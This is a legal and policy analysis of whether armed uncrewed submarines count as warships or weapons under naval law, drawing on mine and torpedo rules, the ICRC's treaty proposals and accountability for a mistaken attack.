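The US Navy's legal handbook, last revised in 2022, says that a warship's commanding officer and crew need not be aboard. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which an international group of experts wrote and the US Naval War College published, goes further and accepts that a warship may be autonomous. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, one of its authors, defends this view in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He argues that the definition of a warship was meant to secure military discipline, because privateers often had criminals in their crews, and not to require people aboard. On his reading, any state may designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship.

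*From technology to law* takes the opposite view and reads "manned by a crew" as requiring people aboard. It accepts that an officer ashore could command a drone by remote control. A fully autonomous drone would also fail the requirement for a commanding officer, because a program can't hold an officer's commission. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), by Michael Schmitt and David Goddard, also considers warship status unlikely.

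Nasu and Letts agree that the plain wording counts against uncrewed warships, but they point out that the delegates of 1907 can't have meant to exclude a technology they had never considered. They took no side and expected state practice to settle the matter. Letts later helped write the Newport Manual, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual*.

Even if remote command is enough, an officer cannot remotely command a submarine while it is running deep, so supporters also have to show that an officer can command a vessel through orders given before it sails. Ordinary naval practice partly supports this, since a captain remains in command while asleep and the officer on watch follows standing orders. But the watch officer can wake the captain, whereas nobody can consult the officer responsible for a vehicle that won't listen for messages for another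 two days. Command in advance therefore stretches the idea of command considerably further than standing orders do.

The argument from discipline also depends on who is bound by that discipline. *From technology to law* notes that a drone run entirely by contractors or civilians would not qualify as a warship. If a navy left the manufacturer's engineers to write target descriptions and run patrols, that would be a partial return to privateering.

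States have not agreed on an answer. Australia's classification manual puts remote and autonomous craft among "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Since 2019, a group of experts has been revising the San Remo Manual of 1994, the older and more widely used restatement of the law. Heintschel von Heinegg, who has left the group, reports "considerable opposition" within it to counting certain uncrewed vessels as warships. The revision has reached the drafting stage, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*.

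The American position is partly a matter of policy. *Employment Considerations in the Use of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Tokarick, 2005), written by an American naval officer, called the existing law "ambiguous at best" and urged the United States to shape it through its own practice. That is a normal way for the law of the sea to develop, but it makes the handbook weak evidence of what other countries accept. Nasu and Letts warn that pressing the claim could lead coastal states alarmed by armed robots to restrict the passage of ordinary warships as well.

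### The duties that come with being a ship

A navy that claims a warship's rights for its vehicle may also take on a warship's duties. Sparrow and Lucas think some of those duties would be stricter for a vessel with no crew. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to check what they are attacking, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own people. The captain of a crewed submarine can reasonably refuse to surface beside a suspected warship for a better look. An uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to lose, so it might have to surface, use active sonar or even wait for a human to authorise the attack.

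Sparrow and Lucas also describe the reply that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces that depend on it. They expect other countries to find this unpersuasive if it means putting a machine's safety ahead of human lives.

The duty to rescue people from the water raises a similar problem. A vehicle could hardly take survivors aboard, but it could release life rafts or a radio beacon, though this could reveal its position. Nobody expects a cruise missile to help survivors. A navy might therefore prefer to call its vehicle a warship when it passes through a strait and a weapon after it has sunk a ship, but the two positions are inconsistent.

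Treating the vehicle as part of another ship's equipment, like a warship's boats, avoids the choice between ship and weapon. Takeo Imura, writing for CIMSEC, lists this option alongside treating it as a warship or as a non-commercial government vessel. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while its mother ship, the *Bowditch*, was recovering it. The glider could be considered the ship's equipment, but Nasu and Letts say China had no right to take it in any case, because it was US government property.

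This approach works best when a parent ship is nearby and in control. It suits Poseidon when a crewed submarine launches it, but becomes less convincing as the weapon travels thousands of miles on its own. It does not suit an Orca that sails from a pier.

### Mines and torpedoes

If the vehicle is a weapon, captains are the wrong precedent for it. Mines and torpedoes have struck ships without contact with the people who deployed them for well over a century, and the law regulates them by limiting what they can do after people lose control of them.

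Both sides laid large numbers of contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was a response to the danger for merchant shipping. It has three main technical rules:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- A moored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
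- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

The convention covers only the contact mines of its day, but its principles have become customary law and guide the use of modern mines too. A moored mine that stays in place may remain armed for much longer than an hour, but whoever laid it must record its position and normally has to warn shipping about the area.

The CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at the sound of an enemy submarine, drew little international protest even though nobody took part in the decision to fire. The San Remo Manual's commentary suggests that CAPTOR was arguably a launcher, not a weapon. On that reading, it is an unusually close parallel to an uncrewed submarine carrying torpedoes, because it had no officer aboard and did not need to be classed as a warship.

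Sparrow and Lucas give reasons not to rely too heavily on the example of CAPTOR. It stayed where the navy put it. It hunted only submarines, so crews on the surface had little to fear, and very few civilian submarines could have been mistaken for its targets. It had also never killed a civilian, and Sparrow and Lucas expect opinion to change sharply the first time an autonomous weapon at sea hits a passenger ship. The US Navy's Submarine Launched Mobile Mine is more like a vehicle, because it swims to a chosen spot, where it waits for a surface ship.

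### Captain or mine?

A long-range armed vehicle has features of both a captained submarine and a mine. The captain's precedent supports giving wide authority to someone who can answer for how they use it, while the mine's supports narrow authority that ends automatically.

| | Captain | CAPTOR mine | Long-range armed vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can attack | Wherever orders allow | Near its mooring | Across a large patrol area |
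| How it chooses a target | Judgement within the rules of engagement | A matching sound | Usually a matching sound or other programmed description |
| Who can notice that the task has lapsed | The captain and officers | Nobody | Nobody aboard, unless the software can work it out |
| Who can answer for an attack | The captain | People elsewhere | People elsewhere |

An armed uncrewed submarine resembles a captain mainly in its reach and the variety of its missions, but it is closer to a mine in how it decides and who answers for it. Software that could interpret its orders would bring its judgement closer to a captain's, but there would still be nobody aboard to answer for the attack.

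Some people would apply the mine rules directly. Sparrow and Lucas note the argument that armed autonomous submarines are sophisticated drifting mines and should therefore be illegal. *From technology to law* proposes a future rule that a fully autonomous drone should disarm within an hour of losing contact with headquarters. Under that rule, an Orca that listened for orders every 50 hours would be unarmed for 49 of them. The rule would in effect ban attacks by drones that are out of contact. That may be the right policy, but the 1907 convention doesn't require it.

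A drifting mine is dangerous because nobody knows where the current will take it. A vehicle that navigates reliably and stays inside a known area is more like a moored minefield. If it loses track of its position, it is like a mine that has broken its mooring, and it should certainly disarm. It should also disarm on a fixed date. Sparrow and Lucas argue similarly, from the rules on clearing mines after a war, that such vehicles must be able to make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set period.

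The torpedo rule is harder to apply to uncrewed submarines. Nasu and Letts think a vehicle built for a single attack probably counts as a torpedo, while one that its owners can recover and reuse probably doesn't. But it is hard to say when a vehicle that can turn round and search again has missed.

Neither precedent settles how merchant crews will react. If they refuse to sail through waters where autonomous submarines may be hunting, trade will suffer even if the submarines never make a mistake. Sparrow and Lucas compare this with the early disputes over crewed submarines, which governments eventually allowed, and expect governments to allow autonomous ones too.

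### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 24 November 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC wants a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and on using any that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", among which it lists warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day is a military objective only through its use, and may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. A merchant ship that has landed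 troops and gone back to carrying grain would be a similar case at sea.

An uncrewed submarine that hunted only frigates could therefore satisfy part of the ICRC's proposal. The requirement to anticipate effects would be harder to meet on a long dive, because the commander's knowledge of the traffic gets older every hour. Restricting targets to warships also doesn't help if the software mistakes a liner for a warship. In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC observed that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against warships, but generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. A vehicle running deep might operate where there are no civilians but have no one supervising it.

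None of this is binding, since the Geneva conference that month did not open treaty negotiations.

### After a wrongful attack

Suppose that an uncrewed submarine mistakes a ferry for a frigate and sinks it two days after its last contact. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, report that states agree a machine can't be held accountable, and ask how accountability would work in practice. Several people had a part in sinking the ferry, and they may have committed very different faults, or none.

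The officer who launched the vehicle had the last chance to keep it in harbour. If the officer sent it across a ferry route when it was approved only for the open ocean, the officer is clearly at fault. Blame is much less clear if the officer followed tested procedures and the software had a hidden flaw. Under a political declaration on military AI, commanders should "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean a deliberate decision for the particular case, based on what the system does, the officer's training on it, the target and the surroundings. An officer can meet that standard at launch and the vehicle can still sink a ferry two days later.

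The officer who wrote the orders chose the target description, the boundaries and the expiry date. Investigators can read the description afterwards and see whether it was loose enough to fit a ferry, so this kind of mistake is easier to trace than a flaw in the software. But the description may have come from an analyst's recording of the frigate, and a lawyer may have approved it.

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials approve types of autonomous weapons rather than individual attacks. They would deserve blame if they had approved a weapon on the basis of poor tests. Congress could question them, but prosecuting them would be difficult unless they had known of the danger.

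The maker is at fault if it hid a defect, but otherwise it has strong protection in the United States. The Supreme Court limited suits over military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he couldn't open the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter. A contractor is generally protected from such suits if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

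An attack that looks wrongful may not be a crime. Sparrow and Lucas imagine an enemy ship that surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it. The sinking is a tragedy, but the captain has done nothing illegal. If an uncrewed submarine is a weapon, the officer who launched it before the ship surrendered has also done nothing illegal. If it is a vessel, it must be able to recognise a surrender before it fires. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that the torpedo comparison holds when days pass between launch and attack, as they easily could with an uncrewed submarine.

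Criminal law is poorly suited to most of these cases, because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. Navies also punish lesser faults, as when a court martial convicted Loughlin of negligence. A state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of anything.

### Should the officer who sends it answer for everything?

*The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), written by an American naval lawyer at the Naval War College, argues that the navy's existing rule, which makes a commanding officer responsible for what subordinates do, should also apply to machines. It opens with an imagined trial in 2026 of a captain charged over "a decision everyone agrees she did not make". An autonomous system had misidentified an approaching vessel and failed to alert her, and several of her crew died in the collision.

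The story follows a real case. In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had gone to bed. The officer in charge of the bridge neither gave way nor called him, although navy procedures required the call. The navy removed the captain from command and charged him, then dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their merits.

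Pyle asks why a captain who is responsible for an unpredictable young officer's mistakes should be less responsible for a predictable machine's. She also expects that holding commanders fully responsible will discourage them from using machines whose behaviour is uncertain.

One objection is that captains train and supervise their subordinates and can take them off watch, but may have almost no influence over software that a contractor supplies. Pyle raises this objection and replies mainly that machines are predictable. In 2019 she could assume that a machine would respond consistently as programmed. Her reply is weaker now because current AI models can give different answers to the same question.

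Pyle also quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that "command responsibility" can't fill the gap because it concerns authority and obedience between people. Under this doctrine of international law, commanders can be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their troops from committing. Pyle distinguishes this from the navy's own practice of holding captains responsible, which doesn't depend on a subordinate having committed a crime. Leveringhaus's objection therefore does little to weaken her proposal that the navy should discipline the officer in charge.

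Identifying that officer is harder. The *Fitzgerald* had one captain, but an uncrewed submarine may have a squadron commander, a mission planner and several shifts of operators, each with a reason to blame the others. The warship definition would help, since it requires one commissioned officer whose name is on an official list. A navy could adopt that rule even if it regarded the vehicle as a weapon, and make a named officer accept each vehicle before it sails.

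For that to be fair, the officer would have to see the test results and be free to refuse the vehicle without damage to his or her career. Pyle's deterrent depends on the same freedom. A captain who fears a court martial can still hold fire after seeing the target through the periscope, but the officer ashore has to decide before the vehicle dives, without seeing a target.
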